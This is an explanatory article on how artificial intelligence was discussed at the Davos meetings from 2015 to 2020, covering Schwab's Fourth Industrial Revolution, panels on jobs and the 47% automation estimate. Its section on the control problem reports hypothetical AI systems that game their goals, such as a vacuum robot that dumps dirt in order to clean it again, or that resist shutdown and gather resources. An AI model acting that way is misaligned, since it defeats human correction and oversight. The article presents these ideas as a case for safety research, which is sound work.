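# Artificial intelligence at the Davos meeting before ChatGPT, 2015 to 2020

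## The Davos meeting and the state of AI in the years before ChatGPT

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss foundation that brings business, political and academic leaders together each year in the Alpine town of Davos, normally in January. Artificial intelligence (AI) was on the programme for years before November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and brought the technology to wide public attention. Three episodes stand out between 2015 and 2020. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, built the 2016 meeting around what he called the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Panels and reports examined how intelligent machines would affect jobs. In January 2020, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, called for governments to regulate AI.

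### How the meeting works

Schwab, then a business professor in Geneva, started the organisation in 1971 and invited 450 executives from Western European firms to its first gathering. Political leaders joined from 1974. The January 2020 meeting drew about 3,000 people, including 674 from the United States and 270 from the United Kingdom. Most participants come from business, so AI researchers who spoke at Davos were speaking mostly to executives. In 2014, *The Economist* counted 1,595 participants from business, 364 from government, 246 from non-governmental organisations, 234 from the press and 183 from academia.

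Companies also pay for most of it. The Forum has about 1,000 member firms, typically with a turnover above five billion dollars, and their fees rise with their involvement. In 2014 the Forum raised the price of its top tier, "Strategic Partner", to 600,000 Swiss francs a year (about $628,000). The World Economic Forum's *Our Institutional Framework* describes the organisation as impartial and "not tied to any special interests". Critics have disputed this, pointing to the influence of its corporate members and to unclear rules about who may join.

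Each meeting has a theme that links the main sessions but does not restrict the others. The 2015 theme, "New global context", did not mention technology, but Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015), a guide to that year's programme for people who work in robotics, lists five untelevised sessions on robots, AI and related technologies. In one, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, debated whether machines will make better decisions than humans. An archbishop helped to lead another, on whether people will remain the masters of their machines.

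The public record of Davos is incomplete. The Forum puts its plenary debates online, and as many as 500 journalists attend, though not all of them are allowed into every area. Companies and governments also hold their own invitation-only events, and outsiders learn what happened there only if a guest chooses to talk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, first attended Davos in 2015 and went to a dinner on the new digital economy. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he recalled that distinguished economists, including several Nobel laureates, stood up one by one and said they would rather discuss AI and unemployment. He did not name them, and he was recalling the dinner seven years later, so his account is weak evidence of their exact words. It does fit that week's public programme, in which, as Robohub noted, jobs and the risks of AI both featured prominently.

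The World Economic Forum cannot make a government or company keep a promise made at Davos. Switzerland recognised it in 2015 as an international organisation for public-private cooperation, but that status gives it no authority to pass laws. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) describes the organisation's role as helping leaders reach a "shared understanding". Governments have sometimes used the meeting to make their own agreements, as Greece and Turkey did with the Davos Declaration of 1988, but any force such an agreement has comes from the governments that signed it. The effect of a call for regulation made at Davos depends on what legislators do elsewhere.

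### The meetings from 2015 to 2023

| Date | Theme or event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | "New global context" |
| January 2016 | "Mastering the fourth industrial revolution" |
| January 2017 | "Responsive and responsible leadership" |
| January 2018 | "Creating a shared future in a fractured world" |
| January 2019 | "Globalization 4.0", with a subtitle that refers to the fourth industrial revolution |
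| January 2020 | "Stakeholders for a cohesive and sustainable world" |
| 2021 | The Forum plans a meeting in Singapore for August, then cancels it in May |
| May 2022 | "History at a turning point", postponed from January |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | "Cooperation in a fragmented world" |

None of these themes mentions AI, although two use Schwab's phrase. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the annual meetings just after January 2020, and leaders did not gather in Davos again until May 2022. That was the last meeting before ChatGPT, which had been public for less than two months when the next one took place in January 2023.

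### What AI could do, and what it could not

Most of the AI discussed at Davos in these years relied on machine learning, in which software improves at a task by finding patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the most common form, people label a large set of examples ("this photograph shows a dog") and the software adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. In another form, reinforcement learning, the software tries actions and receives a reward signal when they succeed, for example when it wins a game.

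*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report by a panel of seventeen experts for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, describes the state of the field at the time. The panel found no "general purpose" AI, meaning a machine able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can. Every existing system did a particular job and had taken years of specialised work to build. Two panel members, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, had been on the Davos programme in 2015.

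Progress within those narrow limits was fast. A second panel from the project, known as AI100, reviewed the years from 2016 to 2021 and listed the gains in *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* Image recognition had become good enough for people to unlock some phones and enter some office buildings with their faces. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were almost everywhere. In 2018 Google introduced a service that telephoned restaurants and booked tables in a synthetic voice. Translation had improved so much that the panel's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* listed the "translating telephone", a goal the AI pioneer Raj Reddy set in 1988, as fully or significantly solved.

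Game playing produced the most famous result. Go is much harder for a computer than chess because it has vastly more possible positions. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five. It had learned from human games and by reinforcement learning, and it combined this learning with a search through possible lines of play. *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, from the second AI100 panel, describes the method as general, although the program itself could play only Go. Later versions needed no human games, and a single design learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind's programs also reached a high level in video games such as StarCraft II.

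Driver assistance spread widely in this period, and production cars could adjust their speed to the traffic and stay in lane. The 2016 AI100 panel was careful about general AI but much too hopeful about self-driving cars, expecting that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace". Five years later, its successors wrote that such optimistic predictions had "failed to materialize", because driving among people demands an exceptional level of safety and the problem had proved harder and more expensive than anyone had planned for. Driverless vehicles did operate in Phoenix, Arizona, where the weather and roads are easy, and outside Beijing, where remote drivers could take over.

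The change that led to ChatGPT came late in the period and got less attention outside the field. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that handles long sequences of words well. Engineers could train such a network on ordinary, unlabelled text by hiding a word and having the software predict it. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey from Stanford, reported that by the end of 2020 AI could, in some restricted uses, produce text, sound and images that people had trouble telling from the real thing. By then Google and Microsoft had each put a language model into their search engines.

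These models still had large gaps. Some scored above humans on question-answering tests, but AI100 found that they did so by exploiting accidental patterns in the tests and remained well below people on questions that arise naturally. They also lacked common sense, which for the panel included understanding what causes what and being able to draw analogies. The gap with people was clearest in mathematics. On a collection of school-competition problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 averaged at most 6.9%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2021), whose writer welcomed a test that was "a long, long way" from being solved. In September 2020, Quanta Magazine (2020) described success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, as a goal that researchers had only begun to pursue. AI systems have since done very well on both, sooner than most people in the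 field expected.

### Two worries: jobs and control

Two fears about AI recur in the Davos record, and speakers often mixed them up. Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI and later the author of *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, separated them in an interview from the meeting, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published. He said that some news stories were about what happens to jobs and the economy as machines take over tasks that people now do. Others were about the research question of how to make sure that machines at least as capable as humans have values aligned with ours. In the first case some people lose even though the machines work exactly as intended, while in the second the machines do something nobody wanted.

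Russell, in his interview for the World Economic Forum, traced the worry about jobs back to Aristotle, who remarked that looms and lyres that worked by themselves would leave no need for workers. Economists had long replied that a machine that does a job more cheaply makes society richer, and that people spend the gain on other goods and services, which creates work for those the machine displaced. Russell accepted that this happens but thought it had a limit. He asked how many people would keep their jobs if technology made a twin of every person, and the twin was more cheerful and willing to work for nothing. His answer was none, because the displaced would have no other work to move into. He did expect people to keep an advantage in occupations that depend on knowing what it is like to be human, such as comforting the bereaved.

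The twins are a good argument against the claim that technological unemployment is impossible, but they are much less useful for forecasting. The argument applies in full only once machines can do everything, and between 2015 and 2020 each system did one thing. How much work machines would take over before they could do everything, and how quickly, had to be estimated from data.

The second worry is the control problem, which is how people can keep machines more capable than themselves acting as intended. It begins with the difficulty of writing down a goal, and does not depend on machines becoming conscious or hating anyone. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt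 on the floor and clean it up again. Russell's more serious example is a system told to reverse the acidification of the oceans, which finds an efficient chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

People ordinarily turn off a faulty machine, but a system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being turned off, since it could not then finish. It may also gather information and other resources, because they are useful for almost any goal. Russell and colleagues called for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. Russell's own proposal is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine would have an incentive to ask before doing anything drastic. It would also let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that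 it was doing something wrong.

Many researchers thought all this was remote. The 2016 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that no machine with lasting goals of its own had been developed, or was likely to be soon. Russell and colleagues answered such doubts by comparing safety research to home insurance, which is worth a modest payment even if a fire is unlikely, so long as the chance is not negligible. They added that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The anecdote shows only that eminent experts can be badly wrong. The insurance argument is stronger, and it is compatible with the panel's findings because a distant danger can still deserve some research now, but it doesn't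 establish how large the danger is.

### The open letter of January 2015

Both worries appeared in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks to humanity's survival, announced on 11 January 2015, ten days before the Davos meeting began. The letter grew out of a conference the institute organised in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes the conference as a private gathering of AI leaders with legal, economic and risk experts, paid for by the institute and by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by the time it was announced, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which also lists the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, among the signatories.

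The letter is milder than those two names might suggest. The text given in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI is progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explains the phrase simply: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It doesn't call for a ban or a new law. That probably helped it win signatures from people who disagreed about the dangers, including all three founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

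A more detailed paper by Russell and colleagues accompanied the letter. Its first short-term priority is jobs, including which occupations machines will take over and in what order, what will happen to wages, and whether changes to education, taxes or the social safety net could soften the effects. The paper also covers control, both the short-term problem of keeping a person meaningfully in charge of vehicles and weapons and the long-term problem of very capable systems that resist correction. Some people called this agenda "anti-AI", a description the three authors firmly rejected.

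Days later, on 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift for grants to fund the research the letter had asked for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Davos meeting opened on 21 January, with Russell among its speakers.

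## Klaus Schwab's "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and the 2016 meeting

The 2015 Davos programme had a handful of sessions on AI. A year later Schwab made new technology the theme of the whole meeting. In November 2015 Davis (2015), in *5 ways of understanding the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, wrote on the Forum's website that the idea was important enough for the next Annual Meeting to be devoted to it. In December Schwab (2015), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, wrote that the world stood "on the brink of a technological revolution". A book with the same title came out on 15 January 2016, five days before the meeting opened. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), the press release for the launch, described the book as an exploration of the Davos theme.

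Schwab (2016) acknowledged in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* that he and his collaborators wrote the book in less than three months to have it ready in time. He called it a primer and a "crowd-sourced" work, drawn from the Forum's projects and from his conversations with business and political leaders. It is therefore a good record of what people around the Forum believed in late 2015 and contains little original research.

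### Three revolutions and a fourth

Schwab dated the first industrial revolution from about 1760 to about 1840, when steam engines and railways brought in mechanical production. The second began in the late 19th century and continued into the early 20th, as electricity and the assembly line made mass production possible. The third began in the 1960s with semiconductors and mainframe computers, followed by personal computers in the 1970s and 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. The fourth, he said, began at the turn of the 21st century and was characterized by mobile internet available almost everywhere, AI and machine learning, and smaller, cheaper and more powerful sensors.

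Schwab knew that some academics considered these developments part of the third industrial revolution. He gave three reasons for disagreeing. The first, which he called velocity, was that change now comes at an exponential rather than a linear pace, because each new technology helps people build more capable ones. The second, breadth and depth, was that many technologies are combining, and that they change "who" people are as well as what they do. The third, systems impact, was that whole countries, companies and industries are being transformed. He thought the real novelty underlying all three was a fusion of physical, digital and biological technologies.

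Schwab's evidence for velocity is weak. He pointed out that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, whereas the internet spread worldwide in less than a decade. But by his own dates the internet belongs to the third revolution, so its rapid spread cannot mark the start of a fourth. In the same passage he noted that more than half of the world's people, about four billion, still had no internet access. Exponential change was not new either. A chart in his appendix shows the price of computer storage falling by a factor of about ten every five years from 1980 onward.

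He had better evidence for breadth. The Human Genome Project took more than ten years and $2.7 billion to read one human genome. By 2016 a laboratory could do it in a few hours for less than $1,000, and cheap computing was a large part of the reason. For systems impact he compared Detroit with Silicon Valley. In 1990 Detroit's three biggest companies had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees. In 2014 Silicon Valley's three biggest had revenues of $247 billion, 137,000 employees and a market value about thirty times as high. This compares different kinds of business, so it doesn't show that any single industry could operate without most of its workers.

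The numbering came from Germany, where people had talked of "Industry 4.0" since the 2011 Hannover Fair, an industrial trade show. They meant "smart factories" in which networked machines work together and can tailor each product to its buyer. Schwab widened this idea about manufacturing to include gene sequencing, nanotechnology, renewable energy and quantum computing, along with their effects on society.

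### The critics

Elizabeth Garbee, writing in Slate the week after the meeting, traced the phrase back to 1940, when Albert Carr used "fourth industrial revolution" for modern communications. Later writers applied it to atomic energy in 1948, electronics in 1955, computers in the 1970s and information technology in 1984. She also objected that exponential growth is nothing special, since anything that grows by a constant percentage, such as a savings account, grows exponentially. She thought that every industrial revolution had brought unprecedented promise and risk, and that the spinning jenny had threatened weavers just as robots were threatening nursing staff.

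People applied the label "fourth industrial revolution" too early in 1948. It could still fit in 2016, but anyone who used it after that had to show that it did. Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer whose book *The Third Industrial Revolution* came out in 2011, argued in January 2016 that Schwab had not done so. Digital technology turns living things, as well as sounds and pictures, into information that machines can process, so Rifkin saw the merging of the physical, digital and biological as part of the third revolution's spread. He had an obvious interest in keeping the count at three, but his argument directly addresses the fusion on which Schwab's case rests.

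Ian Moll, an education scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, reached a similar conclusion in 2021 through social history. He argued that an industrial revolution has to transform work and social relations as well as machines, and that the changes under way extended those of the computer age. Schwab's three reasons can't settle the matter, because he never said how much faster or broader change must be to count as a new revolution.

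Garbee also had a more practical complaint. Schwab wrote that the institutions needed to govern new technology were "inadequate at best and, at worst, absent altogether". She replied that researchers in fields such as responsible innovation had worked for decades on the questions leaders were discussing in Davos, and that Schwab and his colleagues had either missed this work or ignored it.

### AI's place in the book

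Schwab sorted the technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution into three groups. The physical group consists of autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, advanced robotics and new materials. The digital group covers the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections), the blockchain (the shared ledger behind Bitcoin) and platforms such as Uber. The biological group consists mostly of methods for reading and editing genes.

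AI has no heading in any of these groups. Schwab treated it mainly as part of other technologies, such as drones and robots, and discussed it directly in a couple of paragraphs about machine learning, translation software and Apple's assistant Siri. He expected that talking to computers would "soon become the norm", a prediction that has held up well. His strongest words about regulation were about biology, where he saw "the greatest challenges" for both rules and social norms, above all in the prospect of genetically edited babies. That worry was reasonable, since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two such children less than three years later.

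Schwab gave the control problem a few lines. In a section on identity and ethics, he quoted a newspaper article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, who wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Schwab introduced the quotation with a warning that special interests could manipulate new discoveries. This warning concerned who controls AI, and he did not discuss whether AI can be controlled.

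He turned instead to OpenAI, which he called an "interesting development". Sam Altman and Elon Musk had announced it the month before as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in committed funding. The book presents OpenAI, which would later make ChatGPT, as an example of how technology can empower individuals. In a box on ethical questions, he asks readers to imagine machines "out-thinking us", but his examples are Netflix film recommendations, dating sites and a robot doctor with a near-perfect record of diagnosis.

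In the appendix to his book, Schwab listed eight possible negative impacts of using AI to make decisions. The last is "Existential threat to humanity", which follows job losses, hacking and "Falling foul of the algorithm". He did not explain the phrase, and he had copied the list from an earlier Forum report.

All this takes up about a page in a book of more than 150. Schwab gave weapons more space and more careful thought. He described sentry robots with machine guns on the border between the two Koreas, which people still operated but which could be programmed to pick targets and fire by themselves. He wanted international treaties on such technologies, feared that regulators would fall behind, and suggested that companies and other private groups might have to take the lead.

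Schwab gave the control problem little space, which was roughly in line with expert opinion at the time. It also suited the book's aim of persuading leaders that they could shape technology. He ended by calling the new technologies "tools made by people for people". Hawking and his co-authors doubted that this would stay true of AI, but an executive could easily read the whole book without learning their reasons.

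### The tipping-point survey

Schwab's forecasts for specific dates come from a March 2015 survey by one of the Forum's expert groups, the Global Agenda Council on the Future of Software and Society. The head of a software industry association chaired the council. According to the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), the council drew up 21 "tipping points", moments at which a technology reaches mainstream society, and asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when they expected each one. The 816 respondents could choose answers ranging from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". The organisers then calculated the share who chose ten years or less. Three of the tipping points directly concerned AI.

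| Tipping point | Share expecting it by 2025 | Average expected year |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars make up 10% of all cars on US roads | 79% | 2026 |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | 2025 |
| The first AI machine sits on a company's board of directors | 45% | 2026 |

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 816 respondents had thought an event 60% likely by 2025, they might all have picked a date by then, making the share 100%. The organisers did not ask respondents how sure they were. The averages can also mislead, because they leave out everyone who answered "never". That is probably why the AI director and driverless cars have the same average year, although far fewer people expected an AI director by 2025.

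Schwab presented the results with more confidence than they justified. He wrote that all the tipping points "are expected to occur in the next 10 years", but fewer than half of the respondents expected an AI on a board by then, the lowest share for any of the 21 items.

Americans have roughly 280 million cars and light trucks on the road, so the forecast 10% would be about 28 million driverless vehicles. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had 3,067 robotaxis in December 2025, according to federal data that EVMagz reported. The forecast was too high by a factor of about 9,000. Other companies run driverless cars too, but *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) calls Waymo the clear leader in the United States, so counting its rivals would barely change the result.

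Waymo's fleet has grown since. It had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, when the company recalled all of them (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some had driven into closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), which would be less than a thousandth of the number the tipping point required.

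The respondents were right that the technology would work, but they badly misjudged how long it would take to go from a working car to tens of millions of them. The organisers had listed people losing the right to drive on freeways as a possible drawback. In November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, days before the company issued two safety recalls, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

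**Corporate audits.** This item is much harder to score, because an audit consists of many tasks and the survey did not define what it would mean for AI to "perform" one. Auditors now use AI to read contracts and pick out unusual transactions. If that counts, AI may well have performed more than 30% of large companies' audits by 2025. But accountants still plan the work, judge the evidence and sign the opinion, and they are legally responsible for it. If performing an audit means doing all of that, the share was close to zero. The 75% of respondents who expected this tipping point may have understood it in quite different ways.

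On the page where Schwab gave the 45% figure for the first AI "on a corporate board", he mentioned that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital fund in Hong Kong, had already appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. The BBC had reported the appointment in 2014, so, read literally, the event had already happened before the survey took place.

Most respondents presumably had something more substantial in mind, such as a system with a director's vote and legal duties. Company law generally reserves those for people and, in some countries, other companies, so software like VITAL could be a director only in an informal sense. The question could be read in either sense, so the 45% is almost no evidence of what people expected AI to be able to do.

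Of the three AI items, only the one about cars was precise enough to check, and it proved very wrong. The respondents all came from the industry that hoped to sell these technologies, which may have made them optimistic. The organisers had offered the results only as a "snapshot of expectations".

### The meeting, and what became of the term

The meeting opened on 20 January 2016 during a worldwide fall in share prices. Investors were worried about China's economy, and oil cost less than $30 a barrel. Schwab told the opening session that there had never been "a time of greater promise, or greater peril", but many participants were more worried that week about the markets. In his book he had complained that decision-makers were "too absorbed by immediate concerns" to think about long-term disruption.

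The programme still kept to its theme, with a panel on AI and a new Forum report on the future of jobs. Garbee thought the discussions had overlooked the one thing that was different this time, the threat to white-collar work. However, both the Forum's survey report and Schwab's book have an entry on AI and white-collar jobs. *Revolution Evolution* (2016), a friendly if slightly amused review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, called the book "admirably short and graceful" and a "breathless tour".

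Garbee had written that every earlier attempt to launch a "fourth industrial revolution" had failed to win any economic, social or political support. This one succeeded, largely because the Forum built an organisation around the name. It opened a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in 2017 and launched a network of similar centres where governments and companies work together on policy for new technologies. The World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* counts 24 centres in 18 countries. Their projects include putting public services online in Serbia and teaching digital skills to thousands of people in Azerbaijan. Business Report (2026) noted that the Forum announced five new centres at Davos in January 2026.

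The spread of the centres is evidence that governments found the label useful, but it doesn't show whether Schwab was right to count a fourth industrial revolution. Much of the centres' work would make as much sense under another name, and the Forum seems to be moving towards one. Its website now lists *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a World Economic Forum video about the original centre, under the heading "Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation", although the international network keeps the older title. The Forum called its January 2025 meeting "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", and the announcement of a new centre in Oman, published in European Business Magazine, uses both "Intelligent Age" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution". AI had no heading of its own among Schwab's technologies in 2016, but it is first on the list of subjects that the Oman centre will work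 on.

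## Panels and reports on machine intelligence and jobs

Schwab wrote little about AI, but the Forum held a televised panel on it in both 2015 and 2016, and Russell spoke at each. The dangers raised in 2015 were mostly weapons and the loss of privacy. The 2016 panel discussed lawyers and doctors, as well as machines that might escape human control.

### "A Brave New World?", 22 January 2015

The 2015 panel discussed how AI, smart sensors and social technology would change people's lives. The World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015) lists Russell alongside Rodney Brooks, founder of the robot maker Rethink Robotics; Anthony Goldbloom of the data-science company Kaggle; Hiroaki Nakanishi, head of the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi; Kenneth Roth, head of Human Rights Watch; and the Japanese presenter Hiroko Kuniya.

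Carter (2015) reported for the news agency AFP, in *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite*, that much of what the speakers said was cheerful. Russell described a robot that could do a load of laundry but could not find the missing sock. Brooks expected rapid growth in home robots that would help old people in and out of the bath when they chose. He was too hopeful, since very few old people have such a robot. Goldbloom thought that software could grade essays more reliably than teachers could, but that schools were a long way from using it. By 2024, sooner than he expected, Texas was using software to score most of the written answers in its state school tests.

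In the main warning, Roth opposed fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. He asked how a machine would judge whether a child stumbling towards the front line was lost or a suicide bomber. Russell said such weapons would leave a human soldier with a life expectancy of "about 10 seconds" on the battlefield. Machines that judged people better would weaken Roth's objection but not Russell's, which grows stronger as the weapons improve.

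Roth was also concerned about privacy. He held up his phone, said that the government could access all the data on it, and asked what would happen once people had robots at home. Goldbloom replied that he gave up privacy for convenience and didn't worry about it. Carter did not quote Brooks or Nakanishi on the dangers.

The control problem came up elsewhere that week. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, heard a lot of talk in Davos about the "Singularity", a supposed point at which computers surpass humans. In Robohub's *Forget Singularity, let's talk Multiplicity* (2015), he said most roboticists considered the idea nonsense and there was "no sign" of computers getting better at creativity, design or any form of innovation. He preferred to think about groups of people and machines working together, and said Brooks agreed with him in principle. His evidence was good for 2015, but AI systems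 now write working software and prove new theorems.

Russell gave his own view that October in a joint interview with the robotics executive Corinna Lathan (Lathan's *Q&A*, 2015). He put autonomous weapons in the near term, job losses in the medium term and superhuman AI further off, after several breakthroughs. He thought it was too early to write regulations for superhuman AI, but not to work on the technical question of keeping it under human control.

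### "The State of Artificial Intelligence", 20 January 2016

Russell made that case to executives three months later. The World Economic Forum's *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes his panel's topic as how close technology was to "simulating or overtaking human intelligence". The other speakers were Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, Ya-Qin Zhang, president of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Matthew Grob, chief technology officer of the chipmaker Qualcomm. Connyoung Jennifer Moon of the Korean broadcaster Arirang joined them.

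In a Bloomberg story that Insurance Journal republished, Russell said nobody could use Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when general AI would arrive, because it might need only a few breakthroughs, which are unpredictable by nature. Constellation Research's *World Economic Forum Highlights the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes him as saying that something could go from "never" to happening in less than 24 hours, an allusion to Rutherford and Szilard. He accepted that the risks were not immediate but said research on control had to start now.

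If nobody can predict a breakthrough in general AI, it may be a century away, so unpredictability alone doesn't show that work on the control problem should start now. Russell also needed to assume that the problem would take many years to solve, so that people who wait for the breakthrough will start too late. That was a reasonable assumption, but he supported it with a poor comparison. In Science|Business' *Hope and fear over artificial intelligence* (2016), he said that people would start work right away if a giant asteroid were going to hit the Earth in 75 years. The asteroid is certain to arrive on a known date, but he had just argued that nobody can know when general AI will arrive.

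Moore was much less worried. He put existential questions about AI "up there with" the fear that tiny machines would turn the world into grey goo, or that aliens would pick up our broadcasts and attack. His colleagues cared more about preventing road deaths, giving poor people medical advice, and making narrow-purpose systems work properly.

Another Carnegie Mellon professor, Manuela Veloso, answered Russell outside the session. He had compared a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games within hours to a newborn baby that played at a superhuman level by the afternoon, and said that things smarter than people could obviously pose a risk. "Are we in the business of mistrusting smarter people?" Veloso asked in Swissinfo's *Smart robots divide opinion in Davos*. But clever people usually share most of our needs and live under the same laws, and machines don't necessarily do either. Her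 practical suggestion was closer to Russell's position. Her university programmed robots to stop and ask a person for help when they reached set boundaries. This works as long as the programmer has chosen the right boundaries.

Moore gave the alarming forecast about jobs. He expected far fewer lawyers and doctors, and spoke of "quite terrifying changes" in the job market, but gave no date or number for the decline. He thought there might be more nurses and teachers of young children, because AI could help them without replacing them. He said the AI of the time removed only "the boring parts of white collar work", such as reading thousands of legal documents.

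Zhang worried about the people who would use the machines. People already remembered less because they could search for things, and he thought they might soon forget how to drive. He did not object to this if it freed their minds for something better, but he feared that they would waste the opportunity. He also wondered whether people could cope if the systems failed.

### The 47% figure

The best-known number in these debates came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning that computer-controlled equipment could do the job.

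In "The Future of Employment", Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne started with 70 occupations they felt sure about. After a workshop with machine-learning researchers, they gave each occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Physicians, lawyers and chief executives got a 0.

To extend these judgements to other jobs, they identified three things that machines did badly: handling objects in awkward or untidy surroundings, doing creative work, and dealing with people. They represented these obstacles with nine measures, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes what each occupation requires.

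A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier learned how the nine measures related to the labels. For each occupation it estimated a hidden score, *f*, and converted it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f). A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher scores give probabilities closer to one. The model then rated all 702 occupations, including the original 70, for which its ratings could differ from the labels. For example, the researchers had labelled surveyors as automatable, but the model gave them a probability of only 0.38.

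Finally, Frey and Osborne added up the number of people in each occupation. Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 employed 47% of workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in occupations below that. The 47% figure depends on the cut-off, because an occupation at 0.71 adds all its workers to the total and one at 0.69 adds none.

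To test the model, they repeatedly trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. This shows that their judgements were consistent, but not whether they were right about what machines would be able to do.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that machines could do, not a forecast of unemployment. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, any of which can keep people in jobs that a machine could do. They also looked only at jobs that existed in 2010, so the total excludes work that new technology creates.

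Other economists objected to treating an occupation as a single unit. In a 2016 paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers described their tasks. This allowed them to account for differences within an occupation, such as a bookkeeper who spends much of the day talking to clients while another does not. Their estimate of the share of American jobs at high risk of automation was 9%, down from 47%. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also writing for the OECD, estimated in 2018 that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk and another 32% were likely to change substantially.

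These studies corrected the method more than the assumptions. Both relied on the Oxford researchers' judgements about what machines could do, so neither would have revealed a mistake in those judgements.

### The Forum's count of jobs lost and gained

The World Economic Forum published its own estimate, *The Future of Jobs* (2016), two days before that year's meeting opened. The report was based on a survey of personnel chiefs and other senior executives at 371 large employers, which together had more than 13 million employees. The survey covered nine industries and 15 economies, two of which were groups of countries in South-East Asia and the Gulf. The Forum asked the executives to imagine how jobs in their industries would change by 2020, and combined their answers with employment data.

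The result was a loss of 7.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020 and a gain of 2 million, or the widely quoted net loss of 5.1 million. Office and administrative work accounted for almost 4.8 million of the losses and manufacturing for 1.6 million. The biggest gains were in business and finance (492,000), management (416,000) and computing and mathematics (405,000).

The totals for losses and gains are sums of the net figures for these families of occupations. If companies cut five million clerks and hired a quarter of a million others in the same family, only the difference would count. The 7.1 million therefore understates how many individual jobs the respondents expected to disappear.

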